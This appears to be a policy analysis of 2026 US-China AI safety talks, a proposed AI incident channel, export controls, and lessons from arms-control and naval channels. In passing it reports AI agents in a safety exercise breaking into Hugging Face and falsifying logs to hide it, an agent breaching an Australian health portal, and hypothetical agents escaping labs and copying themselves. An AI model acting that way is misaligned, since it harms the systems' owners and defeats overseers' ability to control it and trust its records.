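The State Department has had a smaller public role. The two press accounts of the New York talks name Bessent and Greer on the American side but nobody from State, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio attended the Shenzhen meeting. His department's San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains protects items that would give a hostile party a substantial military or intelligence advantage if stolen or smuggled, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026).

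The department's visible work on AI and China has therefore mostly aimed to limit what China can get. Its officers may still help write or clear Bessent's papers. The Bureau of Emerging Threats has no announced part in the talks.

### What the incident channel would need

The channel has the clearest practical use of any part of the agreement. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that it is separate from the dialogue. The White House gave no starting date for the channel, no list of incidents that would justify using it and no terms for sharing information. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

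American descriptions of what it covers have also varied:

| Occasion | What the channel would cover |
|---|---|
| Bessent after the New York talks, 20 September | National security incidents |
| White House fact sheet, late September | "SI incidents" |
| Bessent's speech in New York, 10 November | Serious incidents |
| EconoTimes' account of Bessent's position, 17 November | Serious incidents involving a government's own models |

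These descriptions don't all cover the same incidents. A criminal gang's attack on an American port using a stolen Chinese model would be a national security incident, but Washington might not see it as one involving its own models. An American research model that escaped from a laboratory and did no damage would fit the last description, but perhaps not the first.

VOA reported that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided the possible incidents into two groups: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The person answering the phone would have a different job in each case. After an accident, the government responsible knows more than its rival and has to decide how much to reveal. After an attack by an unknown group, neither government may know much, and the caller may mainly want help. Sisson thought news of an incident that affected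 nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Paul Triolo thought the likely trigger for a warning was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, while Kyle Chan thought it was serious harm. VOA described two recent cases that show the difference. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

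The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold, but might not meet Chan's. The Australian break-in would probably meet neither, because the portal was in a third country and the breach did not obviously cause serious harm. An official who followed either threshold might therefore not have told Beijing that an American AI agent had broken into a foreign government's computers, though Beijing would surely have wanted to know.

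Officials can apply Triolo's access threshold early, because a company can often tell that an agent has entered someone else's network before anyone knows what damage it will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents break into 300 networks a year and cause serious harm in six cases. Beijing and Washington would exchange only six warnings under a harm threshold, but some would arrive after, say, a hospital had shut down. They would exchange 300 under Triolo's threshold, so each would learn a lot about the other's weak safeguards, and the officials receiving the warnings might stop reading them closely.

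Both thresholds depend on the domestic reporting rules that Triolo thought each country would need first. Without them, an American official could sincerely promise a prompt warning and then learn of an accident from the news.

Someone would also have to judge the reports. If an American company discovered its agent running on a server in Shenzhen, the official on duty would need to understand how the agent got out, whether it could copy itself again and which details would help an attacker. Triolo expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff. The American testers who seem best suited to this work are at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Bessent could lead negotiations over the channel, but he would probably need Lutnick's staff to operate it.

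VOA also reported that Sam Bresnick, who studies AI and China at Georgetown University, thought the most realistic goal for the November meeting was for each side to explain what risks it saw and what it could do at home to reduce them. Discussing recent incidents would fit that goal and give the two governments some real cases on which to test a threshold.

### The November chip rule

The dispute over chips worsened while officials were preparing for that meeting. On 6 November He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and Greer and expressed serious concern about recent American trade restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), the Chinese account of the call, does not mention AI, although the promised exchange was due within weeks.

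Four days later, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the AI dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

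On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a new rule on advanced chips. American controls already prevented Chinese companies from buying the best ones, but the companies could still rent them remotely from data centres in other countries. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users before getting the chips. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that chips will end up with unauthorised buyers.

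Bessent had spent months pushing for action on chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. Rubio and Greer also wanted stricter controls. Lutnick, who oversees chip policy, preferred a less restrictive approach. Bessent hinted at the disagreement when he said on television that the Commerce Department "has the pen". The rule came out hours before Bessent left for Asia with Trump.

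The American official in charge of AI safety talks with China was therefore also a leading advocate of the restriction that angered Beijing that week. He had planned to meet He Lifeng in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies. One official told the Los Angeles Times that he also intended to use his meetings there to raise an espionage scandal at Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market.

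Daniel Remler, who had been part of the American delegation in Geneva, thought Bessent was signalling that cooperation on AI risks would not mean loosening limits on chip exports. Remler also predicted that Chinese officials would "certainly bring them up", whatever the Americans said about the agenda.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November and talked for about an hour. Accounts of what they decided about AI differ.

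In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). This covers civilian as well as military systems, but Xi expressed it as a recommendation. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese readout also included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account.

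Bessent described a narrower agreement the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". A small drone strike would fall under the first description but perhaps not the second. He did not say what counts as human involvement, which could mean choosing the target or having ten seconds to reject a machine's choice.

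Trump gave the broadest version, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi "are going to do some joint guardrails." In September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

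By comparison, officials spent more than a year negotiating the single sentence about nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi approved in Lima. That sentence was narrow, but both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding might cover far more weapons, or it might be a general sentiment that three people remembered differently.

### The case for a finance ministry lead

Bessent won the argument over the chip rule against the secretary whose department had to issue it. If Chinese negotiators wanted details of an American testing method and the Commerce Department objected, he might be able to win that argument too. A State Department bureau director would first have to send the dispute up to Rubio.

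Bessent might also win over sceptics in Congress, as a bureau focused on threats could. The Business Times reported his warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race.

The trade mechanism also gives Chinese officials a reason to keep attending, because He Lifeng can discuss tariffs at the same meetings and Beijing has usually been reluctant to give up trade talks. If another senior American politician visited Taiwan, AI talks attached to the trade mechanism might be more likely to continue than talks run by the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. China suspended that department's nuclear talks over Taiwan in 2024.

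But some of these advantages may come from the presidents. Bessent said that Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A president who wants talks will usually listen to the person running them. Nobody yet knows how much Bessent could do for the dialogue if Trump lost interest, and a future Treasury Secretary might lack both his standing and his contacts in the AI companies.

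### The case against

A finance ministry that offers lower tariffs in return for progress on AI links the two issues. Once He Lifeng knows that Bessent will lower tariffs in return for a better AI incident channel, he can also delay the channel until tariffs fall.

Washington says it has avoided this with chips by keeping export controls off the AI agenda. That might stop American negotiators from offering to relax the controls, but Chinese negotiators can still ask them to. Washington announced much the same policy before Geneva, and the Chinese delegation complained about the controls anyway. He Lifeng would find it even easier to bring up the controls, because he could raise chips during the trade part of the day and again when the conversation turned to AI.

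Bessent and He Lifeng also handle tariffs, farm purchases, investment and rare earth shortages, most of which involve deadlines or large sums of money. A discussion of when to report an escaped AI agent involves neither, so it is likely to be cut short when a meeting runs late. The two leads could leave that work to specialists, but they would have to agree on who the specialists were and let them meet without the trade delegations.

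The objection to having finance and trade officials in charge is stronger for the incident channel than for the dialogue. The dialogue can wait a month for a trade dispute to cool, but a warning about an accident may have to arrive within minutes, possibly on a day when Washington has just announced new tariffs. A permanent technical office could run the channel even if Bessent had negotiated it. This would keep most of the benefit of his access to the president and leave the channel less exposed to his disputes with He Lifeng.

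### How separate the talks are

The talks partly pass the agenda test. Human control, model testing and incident warnings are proper subjects for AI safety talks, and Greer drew a clear line on export controls. But Bessent wanted the discussions to cover both open-weight models and closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Restrictions on open-weight models would affect Chinese companies' business as well as safety, so they would be difficult to discuss without discussing competition.

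The talks have no dedicated officials, at least at the top. Bessent and He Lifeng lead on AI because they already led on trade, and Bessent also played a large role in the chip rule. The technical staff might come from elsewhere, but neither government has publicly named an AI safety official with the authority to hold the next meeting without Bessent and He.

The AI talks have so far followed the calendar of summits and trade rounds. The New York talks took place during the eighth round of trade consultations and just before Xi's state visit. The Korea Times took the promise of an exchange by November to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. The date of 27 November was an exception because it fell between two summits, the second of which the presidents expected to hold in Miami in December. It could be the start of a separate calendar, though trade officials were handling the preparations.

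The chip rule gives some encouraging evidence that talks can persist through disputes. Beijing protested and threatened to retaliate, but Xi still met Trump three days later and talked about cooperation on AI. But he had other reasons to be friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. According to the report, Chinese officials saw divisions within the administration behind the new controls, which gave them a reason to preserve their relationship with the president. If so, the meeting survived because Xi needed Trump's help with chips, and that might not protect a technical session between less senior officials.

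A session on 27 November would test this a little better, because the date fell only eleven days after the rule and no president was due to attend. Even a successful session would not show that the dialogue could outlast the trade truce, which The Straits Times reported would run until 10 January 2027. If the truce lapsed and tariffs rose again, Bessent and He Lifeng would have to keep meeting about AI during a trade fight or let someone else take over the AI talks.

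## Arms control agencies and military channels kept apart from ordinary diplomacy

If a trade fight forced Bessent and He Lifeng to give up the AI talks, their governments might look for officials with no part in the fight. The United States once had an agency built on roughly that principle, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worked on arms limits from 1961 to 1999 and was separate from the State Department. It helped produce several treaties, but presidents could and did bypass it. Some lower-level channels, run by naval officers, communications staff and embassies, have lasted longer.

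### An agency outside the State Department

President Dwight Eisenhower put disarmament under a White House adviser, Harold Stassen, who clashed with the Secretary of State. The Kennedy administration proposed a separate agency instead. According to Graham (2008), in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, John McCloy, who sponsored the bill for the administration, told the Senate in effect that the subject was too important to be "buried in the State Department".

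Graham, for many years the agency's general counsel, explained the reasoning. The State Department's main job is to keep good relations with other countries, and pressing Pakistan about nuclear weapons or accusing Russia of breaking a treaty gets in the way of that. The regional bureau responsible for the country will often object, and it usually wins inside the department. The worry that a country desk may be too friendly to raise anything difficult in talks is almost the reverse of the worry about the Bureau of Emerging Threats.

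The U.S. *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) made the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the principal adviser on arms control to both the President and the Secretary of State. It gave him "primary responsibility within the Government" for arms control, but required him to exercise it "under the direction of the Secretary of State". He also needed the Secretary's direction when he negotiated with foreigners. The agency therefore had its own staff and access to the President, but could not set its own foreign policy.

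The Act also required the agency to study how to reduce the danger of war by accident or miscalculation, including through better communication between nations. The AI incident channel has a similar purpose.

The agency's supporters usually cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In the 1960s the State Department wanted a nuclear force shared with NATO allies, and it opposed the treaty. Graham said the agency was almost alone in the government in arguing for the treaty, and that the treaty might never have existed without an independent agency. The Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* also credits the agency's persistence with enabling President Lyndon Johnson to complete the treaty over the objections of major allies.

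These sources are sympathetic to the agency, but its last director, John Holum, gave another example. He told reporters in USIS Washington File's *Holum on State, ACDA Integration, March 31* (1999) that in the 1980s and 1990s the agency argued the President could no longer certify that Pakistan was not pursuing nuclear weapons. The State Department resisted to protect relations with Pakistan, but President George H. W. Bush eventually took the agency's side.

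In both cases the agency's separate position changed what a president heard, which is good evidence that placement can matter, but the outcome also depended on the president agreeing.

### How Kissinger went around the agency

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), on American and Soviet nuclear forces, were a harder test. In July 1968 President Johnson announced that the two governments would begin them. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia the next month, and the talks he had planned never took place, according to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*. The United States already had a separate arms control agency, but this did not keep the dispute over Czechoslovakia from affecting arms control.

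The talks finally opened in Helsinki in November 1969, under President Richard Nixon. Gerard Smith, who directed the agency, led the American delegation. The two sides soon deadlocked because Moscow wanted to limit only missile defences, while Nixon also wanted to limit offensive missiles, which the Soviet Union was building quickly.

On 9 January 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took an offer to Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin at the Soviet embassy. The United States would accept an agreement on missile defences if the Soviet Union kept negotiating on offensive weapons and started no new intercontinental missiles in the meantime. Nixon and Kissinger kept both the offer and the private channel secret from Smith, Secretary of State William Rogers and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird. They blamed officials for leaks and thought some of them too eager to compromise, and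 Nixon also wanted the credit.

Smith's delegation returned to the formal talks in Vienna that March without knowing any of this. Nixon and Kissinger believed that the Soviet side sometimes took advantage by formally proposing in Vienna something Kissinger had already rejected in private, which the American delegates had no way of recognising. Kissinger finally told Smith on the morning of 19 May, the day before Nixon announced the breakthrough on television, and left many of the details for Smith's delegation to settle.

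In his memoirs, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*, Smith complained of a "random process of high-level and somewhat erratic participation" by Nixon and Kissinger. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official SALT documents, which Mahan also edited, describes the messages between Smith and Kissinger as often "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding".

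Kissinger's channel took about four months to break a deadlock that had lasted more than a year, so it is hard to argue that Smith would have done better alone. But Kissinger wanted the Soviet letter to promise that the two sides would conclude the defensive and offensive agreements "simultaneously", and he accepted Dobrynin's word that this was implicit. After the announcement, there were signs that Moscow did not fully share the American understanding. A delegation of specialists might have insisted on getting the promise in writing.

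The White House also treated SALT as one part of its wider dealings with Moscow. Kissinger was prepared to hold up talks on the status of Berlin to get Soviet movement on missiles. This tactic, known as linkage, may have helped in this case. But it meant that the arms talks did not have a separate agenda, even though the agency legally responsible for them was running them.

### Decline and merger

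The Nixon White House cut the budget of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency by 30% in 1973, after a senator attacked the SALT agreements, and the White House press secretary called it "a research and staffing agency". Under President Ronald Reagan, the Defense and State Departments, the White House security staff and the military chiefs overshadowed the agency, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The State Department and Arms Control*. Reagan's directors of the agency were as often opponents of arms control as advocates, according to the Arms Control Association. In the early 1990s, *Arms control agency faces uncertain future*, in Chemical and Engineering News, reported that the agency had "never functioned as intended" and that its standing had always followed that of its director.

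In *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Tierney (1995), a former special assistant there, argued that the treaties of the 1980s and early 1990s would take decades to carry out and left too little to negotiate to justify a separate agency with a budget of $61.2 million a year. More fundamentally, he thought it wrong to set up an agency to argue for arms control as the preferred way to protect a country, when it is only one of several. He pointed out that Reagan, a sceptic of arms control, had brought Moscow back to the table by building up American forces. A similar objection could apply to an agency for AI safety talks, whose staff would have a professional interest in holding more of them.

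Those who wanted to keep the agency argued that a president needs to hear the disagreement. A department that settles the argument internally sends the President one view. In *Arms Control Reorganization, Then and Now*, Holum, the former director, wrote that "clashing perspectives make better policy".

Senate politics ultimately forced the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to close. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted it merged into the State Department and could delay a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention until the White House agreed. All four of the agency's assistant director posts were vacant by early 1997, and its director, John Holum, expected Helms to stall any nominations. The White House gave in, and the agency closed on 1 April 1999.

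Holum negotiated the terms with Secretary of State Madeleine Albright. The new Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security would attend National Security Council meetings on arms control and could disagree with the Secretary there. He could also write to the President through the Secretary, who could add comments but had to forward the letter.

The State Department's negotiators found this idea shocking, Holum recalled, so he raised it with Albright in a car on the way to a White House meeting. At the meeting they took opposite sides. On the way back she said, "Well, that worked well. Let's go ahead with the plan."

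In *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, Holum concluded fourteen years after the merger that it had failed. He had predicted "more forceful advocacy", but the Under Secretary's separate voice weakened, and technical experts retired or left while generalist diplomats took more of the senior posts. When Washington negotiated nuclear cooperation with India between 2005 and 2007, the department's nonproliferation experts objected, but the department wanted better relations with India and the experts could not take their case any higher. Holum admitted that the deal would almost certainly have gone through anyway, though perhaps on stricter terms.

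Ratz (2013), in *Organizing for Arms Control*, reached a similar conclusion from case studies and interviews, and recommended reviving an independent agency. Holum relied on Ratz's study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be.

Government auditors criticized the State Department's management but did not ask whether a separate agency would have done better. In 2004 the department's inspector general reported unclear lines of authority, uneven workloads and unproductive competition among the three bureaus created after the merger. The department combined two of them in 2005 and 2006. GAO's *Key Transformation Practices Could Have Helped in Restructuring Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2009) found that the department could not show it had met its aims. The department had cut senior executives from 27 to 20, but the wider group of higher-ranking staff had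 grown from 91 to 100.

A president's interest in arms control seems to explain more of this history than the department's structure does. John Bolton, who became Under Secretary in 2001, soon after the merger, disliked formal arms control treaties, and both Graham and Holum blamed the Bush administration's appointments for much of the damage. Under President Barack Obama, the same merged department negotiated New START, a major nuclear weapons treaty with Russia.

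An opinion article in The Hill urged President Biden to revive the agency, partly to think ahead about an arms race in technologies such as AI. The agency's record gives some support for reviving it, because its best work was showing a president neglected options. The record gives much less reason to think a rival would keep meeting such an agency during a crisis.

### Two navies and a yearly complaint session

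In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed each other so closely that ships sometimes bumped. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. After two rounds of talks, Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement during the Moscow summit of May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement requires each side to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other's formations, avoid manoeuvres in busy sea lanes and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance.

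A navy with a complaint took it to the other navy's attaché, an officer posted at the embassy, rather than to diplomats. Delegations from the two navies also met once a year to review the cases, alternating between Washington and Moscow. The naval historian David Winkler thought both arrangements were essential to the agreement's durability, according to a review of one of his books for Air University.

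The US and Soviet navies also kept their talks private. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute describes a stamp in the office of the head of the US Navy that marked documents for American and Soviet eyes only. At one review in the 1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. An American diplomat who was there called this unheard of in arms control. The admiral would have found it much harder to say this in front of reporters.

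Incidents between the two navies fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo (2012). Winkler's book lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including those with China, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018). At 40 a year, the two navies would have passed that total in eight years, so either incidents kept falling steeply or the two counts used different definitions. The decline also coincided with better relations between Washington and Moscow, which probably account for some of it.

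The agreement's record in crises is better evidence. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) describes how the agreement nearly lapsed in 1980. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan the previous December. In April, the United States complained of eight incidents around the USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May.

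The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, and one of his admirals asked the Defense Department to approve a 90-day delay in case the Navy chief wanted one. Civilian officials there had already thought of postponing the review or moving it to Vienna. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked them out of it, arguing that a delay could let Moscow claim that Washington had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. The review was also where the Americans were supposed to complain about the Harlan County.

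The Americans went to Moscow but refused the lavish outings. Their Soviet hosts were offended, and kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

This channel survived because the meeting had a fixed date and a lawyer took that date seriously, even though the specialists, the admirals, were among those who wanted to postpone it. The reviews continued in each of the next three years, and in 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said the agreement had "worked very well". A pattern of harassment stopped after the Americans complained about it, and the Americans changed their own procedures when the Soviet side objected to how American fighters approached its bombers.

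In 1985 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger postponed the review from May to November after an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, was killed in East Germany. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, this was the notable exception in a period when the two sides had suspended all their other military contacts. Those contacts were also run by the military, so keeping diplomats out cannot be the whole reason this channel survived.

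The rules also had a gap, because they covered only the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through waters off Crimea. The navies had agreed on how to behave where each accepted the other's presence, but Moscow did not accept that the Americans could be there.

### Why the agreement with China has done less

That gap is most of the problem with China. In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1998). It borrowed much from the Soviet model, including yearly consultations, but left out the signals captains use to tell each other what they are about to do. The two ministries added rules of behaviour in 2014 and 2015.

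In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, found that the 1998 agreement between the two countries' defence ministries appeared to have done nothing to prevent or resolve the collision. In 2009 Chinese vessels harassed the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. Some were trawlers whose civilian crews seemed to be acting under official direction, and an agreement between defence ministries is poorly suited to dealing with civilian vessels.

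Scholars give several reasons why the agreement has worked less well, one of which is that the two governments disagree about the law. China claims the right to keep foreign military surveillance out of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, whereas the United States treats most of those waters as open to everyone. Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* calls the two readings "diametrically opposed" and argues against copying the Soviet agreement, partly for this reason.

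The United States and China also want different things. The American and Soviet navies both sailed all over the world, and each had ships that the other could endanger. Off China's coast, the Americans do most of the surveillance, and the Chinese want them to leave. According to a study by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, China harasses American ships and aircraft to raise the costs and risks of surveillance. If so, rules that made these encounters safer would work against China's purpose. The Diplomat's *US and China Conclude Annual Military Safety Talks in Hawaii* (2017) concluded that both sides wanted safety, but that the United States cared more about continuing its surveillance and China cared more about ending it.

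The U.S. Naval Institute's article also points to publicity and the level at which the agreements were signed. Each side now tends to learn of the other's alleged misconduct through social media, so a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit that his pilots flew badly. Warner and Gorshkov signed the U.S.-Soviet agreement for their governments, while the Chinese agreement binds only two ministries. China's defence ministry has broken off contacts when the country's leaders told it to, usually over Taiwan. The article recommends a new agreement between the two governments, ideally signed at a summit.

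Rank is the less convincing explanation. When Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, it also suspended the climate talks, though Kerry reported directly to Biden. A leader who can order a ministry to stop talking can usually order the rest of the government to stop too. The difference in interests explains more because it accounts for both the incidents and the interruptions. The meetings still resumed, and the two sides met in Shandong in November 2024, according to Nghien Cuu Bien Dong's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*, and in Shanghai in November 2026.

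### The risk reduction centres

In 1983 a Senate working group led by Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had signed the naval agreement before entering the Senate, proposed that Washington and Moscow set up nuclear risk reduction centres. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes an ambitious plan in which the centres would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, stay in contact during any episode of nuclear terrorism, and discuss each side's forces and doctrines.

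In September 1987 the two governments agreed to a more modest plan, with a centre in each country. The American centre opened inside the State Department on 1 April 1988 to send and receive the information that arms control agreements require. By 2012 it was exchanging messages with more than 55 governments.

Most of the centre's work is routine. For example, when the United States has to notify Russia of a missile launch, an agency drafts the notice, and a watch officer checks that it follows the required format and complies with the treaty. Other staff review it, and the centre sends it in English within the time allowed, according to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. The Russians translate it themselves. When a notice arrives from Moscow, the watch officer translates it and passes it to the agencies that need it.

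This is also a form of clearance, but a much easier one. The treaty's negotiators have already settled what the message must contain, so the watch officer's colleagues cannot easily reopen the decision to tell Moscow. In the AI example with two invented rivals, Halvia's commerce ministry could delay the test tasks for three weeks because nobody had agreed in advance to send them.

The centre is in the State Department, but its line connects to the Russian armed forces, according to TIME. This mismatch hardly matters when a diplomat in Washington is sending an officer in Moscow a form that both know how to read, though matching delegations by rank and subject is important in negotiations.

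The centre already handles some messages beyond nuclear weapons, including those about international cyber incidents (Gamberini, 2024, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*). A bill summarised in Congress Docket's *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* would give it a legal basis under the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. The centre could probably carry a warning about an AI accident, but it would need people who understood the accident. It would also need new linguists, because Chinese is not among the six working languages listed in the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, a page from about 2020.

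A centre like this also depends on the agreements behind it. If a treaty lapses, or one side stops observing it, the centre will still be staffed but will have fewer messages to send.

### India and Pakistan

Every 1 January, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations under an agreement, signed on 31 December 1988, not to attack the places listed. *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes how Pakistani officials in Islamabad hand their list to someone from the Indian High Commission, India's embassy. At the same time, Indian officials in New Delhi hand theirs to a Pakistani diplomat.

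In 2026, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th consecutive time since 1992 (Rediff, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations*, 2026). The exchanges continued despite the Kargil war of 1999 and the long military standoff that began in December 2001. The latest came less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025 (Husain, *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets*, 2026).

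Ordinary diplomats run this channel through the same two foreign ministries that handle every other dispute between the countries. If the argument for separate placement is right, this channel should have been among the first to close.

The exchange has probably lasted partly because each country has reactors within the other's reach, and a strike on one could spread radiation. Stopping would also alarm the other side, since a government that refused to accept the list might seem to be planning an attack. And continuing is easy, because neither government has to negotiate, make a concession or appear friendly in public.

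The channel's modest scope also limits what it can achieve. The two countries are expected only to leave certain buildings alone when they fight. Neither has to prove that its list is complete, and the exchange has not stopped them from fighting.

### What the durable channels share

| Channel | Who runs it | What passes through it | Record in crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | Arms control agency, with a private White House channel | Limits on nuclear forces | Invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped the planned opening in 1968 |
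| Incidents at Sea | American and Soviet (later Russian) navies | Complaints about dangerous encounters | Reviews continued after Afghanistan; six-month delay in 1985 |
| US-China maritime agreement | Defence ministries | Complaints about dangerous encounters | No visible help in 2001; meetings cancelled in 2022 and later resumed |
| Risk reduction centres | State Department; Russian armed forces | Fixed notifications | Direct line since 1988 |
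| Nuclear site lists | Indian and Pakistani foreign ministries | Two lists a year | Unbroken since 1992 |

A channel's distance from the foreign ministry does not predict whether it succeeds. Diplomats run the India-Pakistan exchange and the American end of the risk reduction line, while military personnel run both maritime agreements, one of which has worked much better than the other.

A narrow purpose seems more useful. A naval review that discusses only ships gives an angry government little to attack, and its delegates can truthfully say they took no part in an invasion. A fixed schedule also helps, because when the agreement already sets the date, somebody has to propose breaking it and defend the proposal, as the American admirals found in 1980. The Geneva AI talks had no such date, so they could lapse without anyone proposing to cancel them.

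Whether both sides need the agreement probably matters most, because the two maritime agreements are alike in almost every other way. The Soviet navy had its own reasons to want fewer collisions, while China's navy had a reason to want American captains to worry about them.

But five channels are a small sample, and they may be misleading. Governments find it easiest to design a narrow, routine channel for a subject they already agree on. Such a channel may also survive because it matters too little to be worth closing.

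### Where AI differs

When the Soviet admiral promised to punish a pilot, he could do it because a navy controls its own forces. An AI channel would face a problem from the start, because private companies build most of the advanced AI in the United States and an American official could not make the same promise about an escaped AI agent. The nearest case at sea is the trawlers around the Impeccable, whose civilian crews fell outside an agreement between two defence ministries.

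Both sides also see a near-collision between ships, and each captain has a log and probably photographs that a yearly review can compare. If an AI system copies itself out of a sealed laboratory network, perhaps only the developer will ever know. A complaints procedure would work if an agent broke into the rival's computers, but the rival would have to rely on an honest report to learn of an accident inside the other country.

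Governments must also agree on what to count. A missile launch has a time and a place, and a reactor is a building, but Washington and Beijing have published nothing so definite about AI incidents. Governments could instead choose something easier to count, such as large data centres. Halvia and Torrin might exchange lists of their ten biggest every January and promise not to sabotage them. That would copy the Indian and Pakistani method quite closely, but the lists would not show what the systems inside could do. Halvia's generals might also object to giving Torrin a list of targets.

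AI also changes faster than ships. A captain today could follow the 1972 rules without much difficulty, but a reporting form written around this year's AI agents may miss the incidents that matter in two years. Negotiators would have to revise the form often, and each revision would give both sides a chance to raise other issues.

They could still adopt the practice of sending messages when nothing has gone wrong. If each government had to send a short report on the first of every month, even with no incidents to report, the watch officers would know each other's format before an emergency and would notice a missing message. On the American side, the value of the reports would depend on whether the companies had told the watch officer the truth.
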